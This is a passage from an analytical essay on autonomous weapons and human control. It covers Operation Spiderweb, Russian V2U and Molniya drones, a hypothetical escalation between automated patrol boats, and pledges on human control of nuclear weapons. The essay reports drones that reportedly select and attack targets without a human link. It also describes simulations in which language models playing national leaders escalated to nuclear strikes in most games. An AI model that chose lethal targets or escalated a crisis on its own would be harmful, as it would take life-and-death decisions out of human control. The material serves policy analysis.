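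The reply works less well when the limits were sensible and the software was at fault. The Cove describes Australian commanders having to answer for AI recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed", and a commander who relies on a drone's recognition software is in much the same position. Some of the responsibility then belongs to the people who tested the software and certified it for that use. They need to test and certify it again when it changes, because limits that were safe with one version may be unsafe with the next. The Cove notes an open legal question about whether updating or retraining a model should trigger a new weapons review, at least for targeting software.

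Evidence is another difficulty. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny. A force can't recover much from a drone that has exploded, but before launch it can save the limits, the software version and the commander's reasons. These records would be better evidence of human judgement than a log showing that an officer clicked "approve" after 20 seconds.

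### What drones have done without a link

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used small drones smuggled into Russia by lorry to attack Russian bombers at airbases far from the front. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, some drones lost their signal and switched to a pre-planned route using AI, and their warheads went off automatically when they reached a specific target.

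Sources disagree about how much the machines decided in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security says the drones identified and prioritised targets through computer vision, although operators chose the final target groups. Winberg, in *We have the technology!*, finds little or no evidence of AI targeting in the videos, which show ordinary open-source autopilot software and pilots steering over the Russian mobile network. Winberg argues that a drone that lost its link could simply have landed on the coordinates where a bomber was likely to be and exploded. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) also says operators probably took manual control near the targets. Ukraine claims to have hit 41 aircraft, while Janes assesses that the drones destroyed 12, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more.

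Winberg's account fits the footage better. Either way, this was close to an ideal case for limits set in advance, because bombers are large, stay parked for days, and have few civilians near them. If a bomber had moved, a drone following Winberg's fallback would have exploded on empty concrete.

The V2U is more worrying. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The V2U reportedly uses image recognition to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion. If that's all it can do, a limit such as "military vehicles only" would restrict its targets very little, because a van and an army truck have much the same shape.

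CSIS reports that in May 2025 seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as the machines' own choice, but an operator could have redirected them, because V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July still carried mobile-network modems. Those intercepted in October and November had none, so they are stronger evidence of autonomy because nobody could have steered them by radio. TechRadar adds that only Ukrainian intelligence has classified the V2U as AI-enabled, without independent confirmation.

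A person can set a drone's limits and still cause harm, as a case from July 2026 shows. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes an attack that killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators say the Russian Molniya drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a site, where it picks its final target, such as propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, and the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

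If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and this drone selected only which part of it to hit, although news reports called the drone fully autonomous. Better recognition software wouldn't have saved anyone, since the drone apparently did what its operator wanted. Software that enforces a commander's limits can't ensure that those limits are lawful.

Ukraine reportedly went further in one test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes ten quadcopters that flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government hasn't confirmed it. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage. The reported instruction set no limit on target type, so only the area and the drones' endurance restricted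 them. That might be tolerable over a trench line that civilians left long ago, but it wouldn't protect a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

### When two automated forces meet

A commander can test limits against decoys, fog and civilian traffic, but testing them against another country's machines is much harder because that country keeps secret the rules its machines follow.

Suppose two countries send uncrewed patrol boats into the same strait, each with rules that look cautious. Country A's boats never shoot first. If another boat's targeting radar locks on to them, they turn towards it and lock on in return. Country B's boats always give a warning. They lock on to any boat they can't identify, and if a boat that has locked on to them comes within 5 km, they fire a burst across its bow.

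| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | B's boat can't identify a boat 5.2 km away and locks on |
| 2 s | A's boat turns towards it and locks on in return |
| 12 s | A's boat comes within 5 km, and B's boat fires a warning burst |
| 14 s | A's boat can't tell a warning from an attack and fires back |
| 15 s | B's boat, now under fire, aims to hit |

Both boats stayed within their limits, and neither government decided to fight. Supervisors on shore would have had about 12 seconds between the first sign of trouble and the first shot.

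If each boat could fire only two bursts before a person had to authorise more, this exchange would end after four. With 50 boats on each side the total could reach 200, so the whole force needs a cap too. A's boats could also turn away when another boat locks on. Governments could agree on a few such rules without revealing the rest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed that their ships wouldn't simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other.

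The best-known test of this problem is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their machines to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. This works only if the opponent notices the signal and believes it. Nobody can see a software setting from outside, so a player may accept the danger of a faster machine without gaining any deterrence. RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and it expects machines to be worse at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

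RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game can show that such an escalation is possible but not how likely it is. The study is still more relevant to automated forces than most of the newer simulations, which put language models in place of national leaders. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes a simulation in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had models play opposing sides in a crisis. Models used battlefield nuclear weapons in about 75% of the games, and opponents backed down after a nuclear threat only 25% of the time. An earlier study that Stanford HAI summarises found that five older models escalated in hard-to-predict ways.

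These results are a good reason not to let a language model manage a crisis. They don't show what would happen between two fleets of patrol boats that follow fixed rules and can't choose to threaten anyone. The simulations would be more relevant if militaries let AI agents change the boats' limits during a crisis.

Not everyone thinks automation makes crises worse. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on the subject concentrates on risks such as "flash wars" and neglects the bargaining advantages AI might bring. Better sensors could help both governments recognize that the first shot was a warning, but only if the boats don't act before the governments have that information.

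### The nuclear exception

Governments have been much more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised more in a 2022 joint paper for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

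Under the US–China wording, a president could decide in six minutes based on a warning that software had produced and no person had checked. The three-country pledge should rule that out because it also covers "informing" the decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a computer warning of five American missiles was false. He had no power to launch anything, so a promise that covered only the final decision wouldn't have required a person in his role.

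The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for use if a nuclear attack cut off its leaders. By most accounts, senior officials would activate it in a crisis, and authority to launch would then pass to a small crew in a bunker if two preset conditions were met: the system's sensors had detected nuclear explosions, and its links to the leadership were dead.

All these pledges are political, so a government can drop them without leaving a treaty. In December 2024 the US Congress gave the American position some legal support when its annual defence act made it national policy that AI shouldn't compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Donald Trump inherited Biden's understanding with Xi when he took office a month later. In April 2026 he told Time that he wouldn't let AI make lethal decisions, which suggests a similar position,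 but an interview answer is weaker evidence than a formal policy.

Nuclear weapons are the easiest case for human control because a mistaken launch could kill millions, and submarines that can survive a first strike give leaders less reason to hurry. Yet the pledges to keep humans in control cover only a country's use of its own nuclear weapons, so they don't stop it from letting a conventional drone choose a target in an enemy's nuclear forces. Some of the bombers that Ukraine attacked in Operation Spiderweb can carry nuclear weapons. People chose those targets, but a later swarm with orders to destroy any large military aircraft might choose similar ones by itself. A commander could prevent that by marking bomber bases and early-warning radars as forbidden areas, which is one of the easier limits for software to check. But a commander can only mark sites whose locations are known, and countries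 hide some of their nuclear command posts.
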